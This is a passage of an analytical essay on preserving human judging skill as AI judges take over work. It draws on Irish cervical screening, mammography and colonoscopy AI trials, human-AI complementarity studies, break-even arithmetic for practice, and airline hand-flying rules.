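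Ireland's experience can show how long it takes a country to rebuild a group of expert judges after letting it shrink. Nobody tested individual readers for loss of skill, so the case can't show how much they lost. It also can't show how much faster the rebuilding would have gone without the cyberattack, the construction and the accreditation problems.

In May 2026 the laboratory's clinical director described a trial of AI that marks suspicious areas on a slide. Wright (2026), in *Exploring AI in cervical screening*, says one reason for the trial is that specialists are hard to recruit and keep. Staff would still examine the cells and make every decision. But a place with too few judges has a stronger reason to want AI, so one handover could plausibly lead to another without anybody's skill declining.

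### Months, years or longer

An organisation can check whether lost skill is what stops it taking work back from a machine by asking what would happen if practised judges arrived tomorrow. At AccComp, outside consultants sorted out the faulty reports, so lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle. An Irish public laboratory in 2008 would have needed accreditation, permission to hire and 25,000 smears a year as well as skilled readers. At the chatbot company, good graders could start auditing the AI judge immediately, but they couldn't grade a million answers a month.

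Where skill is the obstacle, the delay depends mostly on who is left. YouTube still had its reviewers and began giving work back to them within about six months. AccComp had lost its main expert but could turn to consultants, written law and old records, and its accountants were still improving after two years. Ireland's laboratory opened more than four years after the country's decision, and could handle most samples only after about eight. Three such different cases can't establish a rule, but simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion.

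Suppose training a judge takes two years, each expert can train one person at a time, and an organisation needs 16 judges. If it has eight left, it will have 16 in two years. If it has only one, the number will double every two years and reach 16 after eight years. If it has none, somebody first has to learn without a teacher. That might be feasible where people can check judgments against written rules or later events, as the accountants could with tax law, but it would be much harder where expert opinion was the only standard.

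In all of these cases, someone somewhere could still teach the skill, so they don't show whether people could take work back if no teachers were left. Ireland could send trainees to courses in England and borrow a specialist from London because laboratories in other countries had kept reading smears. If laboratories everywhere gave that work to AI, the remaining experts would retire at about the same time in every country.

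Ireland also had somewhere to send its smears while it rebuilt. Quest read all of them when the Coombe couldn't, and the official review found no problem with the quality of Quest's work. An organisation that takes judgment back because its AI judge is faulty may have no reliable substitute. Until its people are ready, it would have to keep using a judge it no longer trusts, find another it can't properly test, or leave the work unjudged.

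## Is keeping humans judging worth the accuracy it costs?

An organisation can avoid that wait by keeping some people in practice all along. But if the AI judge is more accurate than they are, each case they judge without it is more likely to get a wrong verdict. The number of extra errors depends on how much more accurate the AI is, and some of the best measurements of that difference come from breast screening.

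### What human-only reading costs patients

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large Swedish trial that compared two ways of reading mammograms in about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain didn't come from calling back more healthy women.

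Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and uses AI for all but 10% of them, so that its radiologists stay in practice at reading without it. If about 7 in every 1,000 women have cancer, those 10,000 women have about 70 cancers between them. The detection rate would be 6.7 percentage points lower without AI, so screening would find roughly five fewer of these cancers.

Other figures from the same trial lead to different estimates. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which would mean that screening without AI misses 14 more cancers per 10,000 women. But cancers that surfaced between screenings fell by only about two per 10,000 women with AI, and that fall may have been chance. Some of the extra cancers found with AI may have been growing so slowly that the next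 screening would have caught them in time, or they would never have caused harm. Five is therefore a reasonable middle figure for cancers found late, but nobody knows how many of those women would be worse off.

Human-only reading also takes more work. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, so double reading for 10,000 women a year would take nearly 9,000 more readings than reading with AI.

Radiologists still read every mammogram in the Swedish AI group. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women that left more of the judging to AI. Mammograms that the software classed as low risk, about two-thirds of the total, counted as normal without anyone reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Compared with ordinary double reading of the same women's mammograms, this approach reduced reading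 work by 63.6% and increased the cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000.

But the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The increase was too large to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. For every 10,000 women, the AI strategy found about 10 more cancers and called back about 70 more women. Both increases came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. In tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, neither rate changed much, so keeping people reading those scans would have taken more time but lost little accuracy.

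In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, a study at a single centre found no significant benefit from AI. *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* (Allegretto) reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the two years before the centre adopted AI and 7.0 in the two years after. With so few cancers, the true change could be anything from about 1.2 fewer per 1,000 to 1.8 more, a range that includes the Swedish gain. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI improved detection in a study of over 100,000 tomosynthesis exams. However, that study was retrospective, and neither study was randomised.

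The single-centre study also shows that people can catch cancers the AI misses. The AI missed 15 of the 171 cancers diagnosed after its introduction, including eight in mammograms it had classed as low risk. Under the Spanish rule, nobody would have read those mammograms.

How AI working alone compares with humans depends on how many people it replaces. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, with slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Another trial in the review, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI alone with two radiologists and found that they detected nearly the same number of cancers (a ratio of 0.98). So keeping two radiologists instead of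 AI may lose almost no accuracy, while keeping only one could lose a substantial amount.

The accuracy lost by not using AI is clearer in colonoscopy, though the outcome measured is less important. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a trial in which the US Veterans Health Administration installed polyp-detecting AI at 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a gain of 4.9 percentage points for the AI facilities relative to the others.

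The veterans' service performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If doctors did a tenth of them without AI, they would find adenomas in about 1,200 fewer patients a year. But the researchers had no data on polyp size, and AI didn't significantly change how many cancers doctors found. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of US health records in which patients examined with AI developed bowel cancer between colonoscopies at nearly half the earlier rate. If AI caused that fall, practising without it would do much more harm than the adenoma count suggests. But the comparison was with earlier practice, and other things may have changed too.

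Dominitz and colleagues could not tell whether the AI had made their doctors less skilled. The service has since bought the devices for all its facilities, so it no longer has a group without AI for comparison.

### Does a person add anything to a good AI?

On average, a person and an AI together don't judge better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. As Margondai and colleagues point out, the result depended on who was stronger. Combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

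Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents did most of the searching for papers and extracting of numbers for the update, and Vaccaro's team made only small checks of their output. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though that may reflect which tasks are easy to divide.

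People can lose the benefit of a good AI by ignoring it as well as by deferring to it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. By one measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but its advice did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight.

Two studies tested work closer to auditing an AI judge, such as spotting deception or checking facts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used the answer from whichever source, human or AI, was more confident on each question. This scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions from people recruited online. Groups of three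 people got 62.5% right without help, and one AI model got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which source to trust would have scored 78.0%.

However, nobody knows which source to trust. Across the 260 combinations that Shi and colleagues tried, their best rules for choosing between sources scored an average of 0.3 points lower than the better source alone. Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't solve the problem either. When people saw one model's three most likely answers, they corrected 20.6% of its errors, down from 36.7%.

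These raters weren't experts, so practised specialists might add more. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for AI, which gave people more room to help. If an AI judge is right 98% of the time, anyone else can add at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.

Some combinations of people and AI are more accurate than either alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports better fact-checking results when the AI's confidence was used to combine its ratings with people's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were the most accurate, because the doctors and the models made different mistakes. The doctors' diagnoses added information that the models lacked. Having people practise without AI could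 therefore improve accuracy in some work, although the gain will probably shrink as AI improves.

### What does practice buy?

In most categories where the AI is clearly better, then, the accuracy lost by having humans practice judging has to be justified by what that practice makes possible later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. People who wait can still develop the land later, but they can't undo development. If they expect to learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra value, because they can act on what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

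Suppose a hospital could hand its scans to an AI judge and gain one point of accuracy this year. Next year, there is a 90% chance that the gain continues and a 10% chance that a change in the scans makes the AI 15 points worse than the radiologists. At the start of next year, the hospital will learn which has happened, but it can't undo a handover.

- Handing over now is worth 1 + (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 15) = 0.4 points.
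- Waiting a year, then handing over only if the AI is still good, is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points.

Waiting is better than handing over now, but a manager who compared handing over now only with never doing so would hand over, because 0.4 is more than zero. If the hospital could take the work back instantly, handing over now would be best, at 1.9 points, because the hospital would get the first year's gain and avoid the later loss. A practice share is meant to come close to that result by letting the AI judge most cases while keeping it possible to take the work back.

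The argument depends on the hospital finding out if the AI has gone wrong, since otherwise waiting would gain it nothing. The hospital may need to use the AI widely to discover its faults, which is a reason to hand over some work early. Or it may need radiologists who can still judge scans alone, in which case keeping them in practice helps the hospital both find the faults and act on them.

The option value of keeping a human skill falls as people become surer that the AI judge works and will keep working, so it doesn't justify keeping every skill forever.

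### When does practice break even?

A simple rule compares the cost with the benefit. Practice pays if:

yearly accuracy cost < yearly chance of needing a take-back × recovery time saved × yearly loss while no competent judge exists

Suppose people judge 10% of cases and are 5 points less accurate than the AI. In each year they do this, accuracy across all cases is 0.5 points lower than if the AI judged everything. Suppose also that if the AI became faulty, people who had kept judging could take over in three months, while people out of practice would need three years, so staying in practice saves 2.75 years. Finally, suppose that until people take over, the faulty AI is 20 points less accurate than competent people would be.

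If the chance of needing a take-back is 2% a year, practice is worth 1.1 points a year (0.02 × 2.75 × 20), about twice the accuracy lost to it. If the chance is 0.5%, practice is worth only 0.28 points a year, less than the accuracy lost. The break-even chance is about 0.9% a year, or one take-back in 110 years.

In the screening programme, practice leads to about five more missed cancers a year. A fault that lowered sensitivity by 20 percentage points would cause the programme to miss 140 of its 700 yearly cancers, or 385 over 2.75 years. Practice would be worth the five extra missed cancers a year if the yearly chance of humans needing to take back the judging was above about 1.3%.

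The table shows the break-even chance for an accuracy loss of 0.5 points under other assumptions. The columns show how much less accurate the faulty AI judge is than competent people.

| Recovery time saved | 5 points worse | 20 points worse | 50 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% a year | 10% | 4% |
| 2.75 years | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 8 years | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Even if a lost skill would take years to rebuild, that isn't enough to justify keeping people in practice. Ireland needed about eight years to rebuild its cervical screening laboratory, but a competent American company read the smears in the meantime, so the loss in each of those years was probably small. An organisation has less need of its own practised judges if it can hire a good substitute, or if it can replace a faulty AI with an earlier version that lacked the fault.

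The least certain number is the chance that humans will need to take judging back from AI, because AI judges haven't been in use long enough to estimate it. Faults may be common even if humans rarely need to take over. When the Google screening system went into trial use at 12 British sites, the mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold for flagging cancer had to be reset, but radiologists didn't have to take over from it.

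The estimate of recovery time saved is also uncertain. It assumes that judging 10% of cases keeps people skilled enough, and mathematical models of skill loss give widely different results on this. It also assumes that the organisation has enough staff, since two practised radiologists can't take over the work of twenty.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this trade-off more fully. In its model, an AI either works or fails, and when it fails a worker does the job alone. Giving a less capable worker more of the job lowers output now but builds skill for later failures. That skill's value as a fallback depends on how often the AI will fail, not on how well it will perform when it works. Likewise, in the break-even rule, the AI's normal accuracy affects only how much is lost by having people practise. So if the AI is more accurate, more is lost during practice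 but the practice is no more useful, and if the AI fails less often, the practice is less useful.

A more reliable AI also gives workers fewer chances to practise. With the learning and forgetting rates in the paper's main example, a worker needs to be involved in 57% of the work to maintain the same level of skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that keeping workers skilled could require much more human involvement as AI improves.

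In this model, however, everybody knows when the AI has failed. The break-even rule makes a similar assumption. It counts the loss only from when the organisation knows it needs a take-back, so it leaves out the value of better audits. If practised auditors noticed the fault a year sooner, practice would be worth another 0.4 points at a 2% yearly chance, or 0.1 at 0.5%. For a fault that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for ten years, practice would be worth another full point even at 0.5%, which alone would more than cover its cost.

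### The patient who pays today

The harm from practising without AI falls on particular people. A woman whose cancer goes unnoticed because the programme used her mammogram for practice is harmed for the sake of later patients, who may never need the skill. Women with extremely dense breasts would lose most. In the Swedish trial, screening caught 71.1% of their cancers with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

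Hospitals already let trainees do work that their seniors would do better, but a senior usually stands by to correct mistakes. A scan read only by a human has no such protection unless the AI checks it afterwards. A patient who understood the accuracy figures would probably ask for the AI. It is hard to defend assigning patients to human-only readings without telling them, even if the benefits of keeping doctors in practice outweigh the lost accuracy.

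They may well favour practice, because the later patients matter too. If the yearly chance of a take-back is 2%, practice in the screening programme would prevent an average of about eight missed cancers a year and cause five. Nobody can name the people in either group in advance. The objection also depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. If the chatbot company's employees graded a tenth of the answers and made a few more mistakes than the AI judge, no individual customer would lose much.

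### Which skills can people let go?

Open abdominal surgery is a skill that people worried about losing and turned out to need less. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, recalls worrying that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

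In terms of the break-even rule, the chance of needing the old skill fell because the new technology improved until it could handle its own failures. The same may happen with AI judges. But this is one surgeon's memory of a change that went well, and it doesn't cover how patients fared in the years before the technology caught up. Surgeons can also usually see a complication that needs attention, whereas an AI judge's wrong verdict may look just like a right one.

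Dominitz made a more general argument in an interview with GI & Hepatology News. Drivers may come to depend on blind-spot indicators and have more accidents without them, but the indicators might still prevent more accidents than they cause. Handing over judgment can therefore be right even if it causes deskilling. If the 6-point Polish fall in unaided detection is taken at face value and compared with the 4.9-point American gain with AI, the AI would have to be off for about 45% of colonoscopies before patients lost out overall. Comparing two countries this way is crude, but ordinary breakdowns would clearly affect a far smaller share of colonoscopies.

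This is a good reason not to devote much to practice in preparation for power cuts and crashes, since people notice those at once and can often postpone the work for a day. It is a much weaker reason when a fault leaves the AI running and giving confident-sounding answers.

### Faults that are hidden or shared

If one radiologist starts missing a kind of cancer, only that radiologist's patients are harmed, and a second reader may catch some of the mistakes. But every copy of an AI judge misses the same cancers. Suppose 100 hospitals use different AI judges, each with a 1% yearly chance of a serious fault. On average, one hospital a year has to return to human judging, and the other 99 can lend it staff or software. If all 100 use the same judge, nothing goes wrong in most years, but about once a century they all need capable radiologists in the same month. The average number of failures is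 the same in both cases, but recovery takes much longer in the second because no hospital can help another.

People who judge without AI are a more useful check on an AI than a second AI is, because they are less likely to share its errors. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the errors of two AI models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60, while those of people and an AI had a correlation of 0.41. If the right answer were always chosen when either source had it, two models would have scored 74.9%, and a person and a model about 78% to 79%. Xu and colleagues also warn that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the AI it monitors.

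Of the considerations here, a hidden fault adds most to the value of practice, because the loss lasts longer and the organisation may have no other way to find the fault. Practice is therefore easiest to justify where wrong verdicts go unnoticed, the skill takes years to rebuild and nobody else could step in. It is hardest to justify where later events expose mistakes quickly or a computer can check the verdict. The chatbot company's employees need little practice to preserve most of their grading skill, because they could probably relearn it in weeks. But customers don't always complain about wrong refund advice, so the company still needs a few people who can audit the AI judge.

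Some people would keep a skill even if it failed this test. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* distinguishes the practical worry that AI will fail from the view that exercising some skills is good in itself, for instance because it is part of living well. Someone who holds that view can reasonably accept a worse outcome for themselves, but it seems a poor reason to give a patient whose cancer was missed.

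### Who would pay for the practice?

An organisation that pays to keep its staff in practice may not benefit, because trained people can leave. In Singh and colleagues' model, if workers care little about how much skill a job builds, firms may invest less in skill than they would if workers couldn't leave. If workers care a lot, firms may compete for them by offering more practice. But that competition favours the more skilled workers, whereas the cheapest way to maintain a fallback is to train the least skilled.

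*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems that divide work between people and AI should give people some tasks they wouldn't otherwise get, at a small loss of efficiency. A company under pressure to cut costs has little reason to do this alone, and its customers can't easily see whether it has. Insurance might help, but *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that selling more cover for AI failures won't reveal which firms have preserved human skill unless insurers inspect how people actually work with the AI.

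The incentive is weakest for faults shared across many organisations. Each of the 100 hospitals could save money by relying on the others to keep some radiologists in practice, but if they all did so, no hospital would have practised radiologists to lend. A national screening programme or a regulator could prevent that by choosing a few hospitals to keep the skill and splitting the cost among all 100.

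## How can judging skill be kept at the lowest cost?

Whoever pays for people to practise judging will want the least practice that still leaves them able to audit an AI judge and, if necessary, replace it. Nobody knows how much that is, because there seems to be no long trial of any method for keeping people's judging skill while AI does most of the judging. But the methods differ a lot in cost.

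| Arrangement | Live verdicts at risk | Main cost | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of cases judged without AI | All in that share | Full human time, extra errors | Airlines' hand flying, effect unmeasured |
| Own verdict first, then the AI's | Few | Full human time | Tested against deference to AI, not for keeping skill |
| Past cases with known answers | None | Staff time, building the set | Teaches trainees |
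| Planted errors | None, if removed in time | A few minutes, writing new errors | Measures alertness |
| Periodic tests without AI | None | Staff time | Pilots' simulator checks |
| A small expert corps | Only those it practises on | Slow take-back | Mathematical models |

### Practising on live cases

The simplest arrangement is a practice share, in which software randomly picks some cases for a person to decide without seeing the AI judge's verdict. The person's verdict is the one that takes effect. People therefore practise on current work with real stakes, and their verdicts can also be used to audit the AI. But each of these cases takes as much human time as it would without AI, and the arrangement adds errors where the AI is the better judge.

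An organisation can avoid most of those extra errors by having the person record a verdict before seeing the AI's, then make the final decision with both in view. The person still does the judging, and the patient or customer still benefits from the AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this partly because the first verdict leaves a record for later audits. Their recommendation draws on research into whether the practice stops people from anchoring on the AI's answer, so we can only infer that it helps people keep their skill. They also warn that people may dislike systems that discourage overreliance.

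People who know that an AI is about to check their work may look less carefully, as people reading mammograms did in one experiment when they expected AI support. Scoring the verdicts they give before seeing the AI's might prevent this. If the AI's verdict is the only answer people see, they will learn its mistakes, so some cases need an answer from another source, such as a later diagnosis or agreement among several experts.

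### Old cases and planted errors

Practising on past cases doesn't put live decisions at risk, and it can fit years of experience into a few hours. Norway's breast-screening programme detected cancer in 0.63% of the women it screened in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. At that rate, a radiologist has to read nearly 8,000 mammograms to see 50 cancers. A practice set of 200 old mammograms could include 50 cancers, and the radiologist would learn the right answer for each mammogram immediately.

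Practising on a set of past cases has drawbacks. People start to remember the cases. A change in the refund policy would make some of the chatbot company's old answers useless. A radiologist who practises on sets in which a quarter of the women have cancer may also come to expect cancer too often. The evidence that people learn from past cases comes mostly from trainees, so using such cases to keep experts in practice is plausible but untested.

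Airport security tests screeners with planted images during live work. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then displays a message that the picture was fake. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice at spotting them.

The chatbot company could do the same by planting wrong verdicts in the queue of someone who reviews the AI judge. If the judge errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who checks 50 verdicts a week sees about one real error, and may never find out whether they caught it. Five planted errors would take a few extra minutes to review and give them five more chances to practice, with immediate feedback each time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

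The danger is that reviewers learn what planted errors look like. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2015) reports a similar problem among 18 Boeing 747 pilots tested in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies resembled those in their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form.

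Varied practice may help. In a simulator experiment, ten pilots practised engine and rudder failures that changed from one run to the next, while ten others practised them in a predictable way. Both groups then faced a new combination of failures. Nine of the pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the others. Both groups practised for about 30 minutes, so the variety took no extra practice time. However, the test came soon after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts.

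### What do airlines do?

Airlines have long reserved some work for people. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised them to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit. It said pilots should do this at least periodically for a whole departure and arrival, and potentially for an entire flight. The captain decides each time, weighing things like weather, traffic and fatigue. The FAA also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless airlines had scientific evidence for them.

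Pilots still do very little hand flying. At three large airlines, they averaged under five minutes per flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional safety group for the Americas. The FAA had encouraged hand flying in an earlier alert, also called *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). By 2021 it was planning to survey airlines about how they had responded to the 2017 advice, explaining that it had found no other source of that information. So eight years after the 2013 alert, the FAA didn't know how far airlines had followed its advice or whether pilots flew better as a result.

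The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious about practice on passenger flights. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also only advice, asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise and monitor how often and how far they deviate from normal precision. Some European airlines require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

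Voluntary practice may also miss the people who need it most. According to one comment in the airline survey that Halldale describes, less experienced pilots practise hand flying less than experienced ones do. Fear of monitoring also discourages practice, so RASG-PA recommends that airlines tolerate larger deviations during practice. Employers should probably keep graders' practice mistakes out of performance reviews, because otherwise graders have a reason to consult the AI secretly.

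Airlines can let pilots practise in good weather because simulators cover the emergencies. An organisation with an AI judge could split practice the same way. People could judge live cases where a mistake would do little harm, and use past cases to practise judging hard or dangerous ones.

### Do regular tests keep people sharp?

Airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, according to *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. In the article, Robert Wachter, who chairs the medicine department at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests designing medical AI that periodically tests or coaches its users.

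Tests give people a reason to practise, but mainly what is on the test. Airlines' recurrent training has traditionally included engine failures at take-off, approaches on one engine and recovery from wind shear, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Casner's 16 pilots did worst at navigating by radio beacon, which they never practised. A quarter of the long-haul captains in the German experiment strayed outside the limits of the licensing test despite regular checks.

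Tests are still the only way to find out whether practice is working, provided they are long enough. Someone who gets 90% of 50 cases right could have a true accuracy between about 79% and 96%. With 200 cases, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%. Short tests would therefore miss a modest decline in one person, but a manager could pool several people's results to see whether the group was getting worse.

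If people regain lost skill quickly, an occasional refresher might be enough. RASG-PA cites a master's thesis reporting that pilots' flying skill returned to as much as 75% of proficiency within five minutes of practice after a break. This result is encouraging for hand skills, but graders get much slower feedback than pilots.

### How many cases are enough?

Breast screening is one of the few kinds of judging with official minimum volumes. American rules require a radiologist to read at least 960 mammograms every two years, or 480 a year. Britain's screening programme expects at least 5,000 a year. The tenfold gap probably has as much to do with how the two countries organise the work as with any evidence about skill. Britain concentrates screening among specialists, while many American radiologists read mammograms alongside other scans.

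With a 10% practice share, the median radiologist in Norway's screening programme would have read about 449 mammograms a year, which is close to the American minimum but less than a tenth of the British one. The actual median was 4,492 a year between 1996 and 2016, according to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*.

Studies that relate reading volume to accuracy can't show how much practice preserves a radiologist's skill. AuntMinnieEurope describes the ideal volume as open to debate, though it notes that Norwegian researchers believe they have found the best range. But the range in which full-time readers perform best isn't the minimum needed to preserve a skill they already have. Radiologists who read more may also be more accurate because good readers choose to read more, or because their departments assign them more. To find the minimum,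 a hospital would have to randomly assign radiologists different practice shares and later test them all without AI.

An organisation can also get more from the same amount of practice by giving it to fewer people. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and two radiologists used to read each mammogram. At the Norwegian median, those 200,000 readings would occupy about 45 radiologists. If 10% of the readings are kept for practice, the 45 radiologists would share 20,000, or about 444 each per year. Four radiologists could instead read 5,000 each, which would meet even the British minimum.

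Those four radiologists could audit the AI, but if people had to take over from it, they could read only a tenth of the mammograms at first. The other 41 would have to relearn, with only four people to teach them. A corps of four is also fragile, as Ireland found when its laboratory lost essential specialists to retirement and sickness. Eight radiologists reading 2,500 each would be safer, though nobody has shown that 2,500 is enough to maintain skill. The best support for a corps comes from Lambiotte's model, in which skill helped recovery more when the people who had it were still working without AI.

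### When AI chooses the cases

All these volume figures apply to an ordinary mix of cases. AI can change that mix, and the number of mammograms a person reads then becomes a poor measure of how much practice they get.

If the AI clears two-thirds of mammograms without a human reading, as in the Spanish trial, radiologists would read a third as many but get almost as much practice at recognising cancer. Among 10,000 Norwegian women, ordinary screening would find 63 cancers. If three of them are among the mammograms the AI clears, radiologists find the other 60 in about 3,300 mammograms, a rate of 1.8%. A radiologist who used to read 4,492 unsorted mammograms a year saw about 28 cancers. The same radiologist would see about 27 in a third as many mammograms if the AI had sorted them first.

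The radiologist loses practice on ordinary, healthy breasts, and may grow used to finding cancer in one mammogram in 55 instead of one in 159. Stricter sorting would skew the mix further. Norwegian radiologists discuss 7.2% of screening examinations in a consensus meeting before deciding whom to call back. If AI left people only cases like those, about one in 11 would be cancer. If people later took the screening back from AI, a radiologist used to that rate might call back far too many healthy women.

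Worse, the three cancers the AI missed are all in the pile that nobody reads. Auditors most need practice on cases the AI wrongly clears, and sorting removes those cases from their work. Practice on live cases should therefore include a random sample of all cases, but this is inefficient. A random tenth of the cleared pile would be about 670 mammograms containing, on average, less than one cancer. A hospital could instead collect old mammograms that the AI had cleared before a cancer was found, and mix them with similar healthy ones.

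The same distortion would arise at the chatbot company if its graders saw only answers on which two AI judges disagreed. The graders would get plenty of hard cases but no practice at noticing confident mistakes that both judges had approved.

### Can AI teach people to judge?

AI can also provide some of the practice. The best evidence that it can improve experts' judgment comes from the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades but improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves were better than earlier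 ones.

A program did the rating, so some of the improvement could be imitation of the programs' style. This is less of a worry in Go than it would be with an AI judge, because the rules of Go determine who wins, and programs that play in that style do win.

Players probably learned from AI because of how they used it. They could choose a move first, then use a program to check how good it was and what would have happened after the alternatives. They had to play tournaments without AI, so they had a strong reason to learn instead of just looking up the answer, and each tournament game tested what they had learned. In contrast, an employee who approves an AI judge's verdicts sees the answer before thinking about the case, and nothing later depends on having understood it.

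Some medical schools have set up exercises closer to Go training. At Johns Hopkins, students work through AI-generated cases and then defend their diagnoses in a dialogue with the tool, according to UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026). An AI judge could train graders similarly if it asked for their verdict and reasons before giving its own. But the training would be poor on cases the AI gets wrong, so the company would still need cases with answers that didn't come from the AI.

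### What hospitals and professional bodies recommend

Much of the medical advice is to think before consulting AI. In an AAMC article, the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus says, "Do the work first, consult AI second." One teacher in the article has students solve some problems with their laptops closed, and another school may ask students to find the hallucinated parts of an AI's answer. ICT&health's *Experts warn* describes a proposal for AI-free assessments, including supervised practical exams. These measures mainly address never-skilling.

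Hospitals are still working out what to do about doctors who already have the skill. Tanner writes that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that part of the job was deciding which skills doctors need to retain. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, another American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. This scrutiny may keep out bad tools, but even an accurate tool can leave trainees with less practice.

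Specialists seem willing to accept stricter rules. Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries for *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026). Of these, 84% wanted training sessions without AI, 86% considered simulation important for maintaining competence, and 70% supported formal rules that included a minimum number of procedures without AI. These are opinions from a field that has barely begun to use AI, so they can't show that any of the measures work. Marchi and Corbetta also cite the FAA as a precedent, saying that it mandates minimum hours of manual flying, but in its 2017 advice the FAA warned against such quotas without scientific support.

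*Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, July 2026) lists deskilling among the concerns of the British Society of Echocardiography, whose members examine hearts with ultrasound. Its remedies are education in data and AI, quality assurance, and leaving the final interpretation to a health professional. These should help people question an AI's output, but someone who signs off hundreds of AI measurements gets little practice at measuring without AI.

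### What does European law require of overseers?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI in many medical devices and AI that grades students. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

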